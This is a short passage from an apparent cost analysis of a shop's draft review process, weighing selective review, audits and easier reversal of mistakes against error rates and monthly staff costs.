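When the error rate is below about 12%, reviewing 200 drafts takes more time than it saves, even if the catch rate stays at 50%. The shop should then review fewer drafts but continue the audits, which would show if the error rate rose again.

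Making mistakes easier to reverse could save more than improving the reviewers. If an escaped defect took two hours to deal with instead of five, the shop could drop the selective review and rely on automatic checks and audits. The number of escaped defects would rise from 63 to 90, but the monthly cost would fall from $53,900 to about $34,100, not including the cost of making mistakes easier to reverse. The calculation includes only staff time, so the shop would also have to decide how many customers it is willing to show a wrong price.
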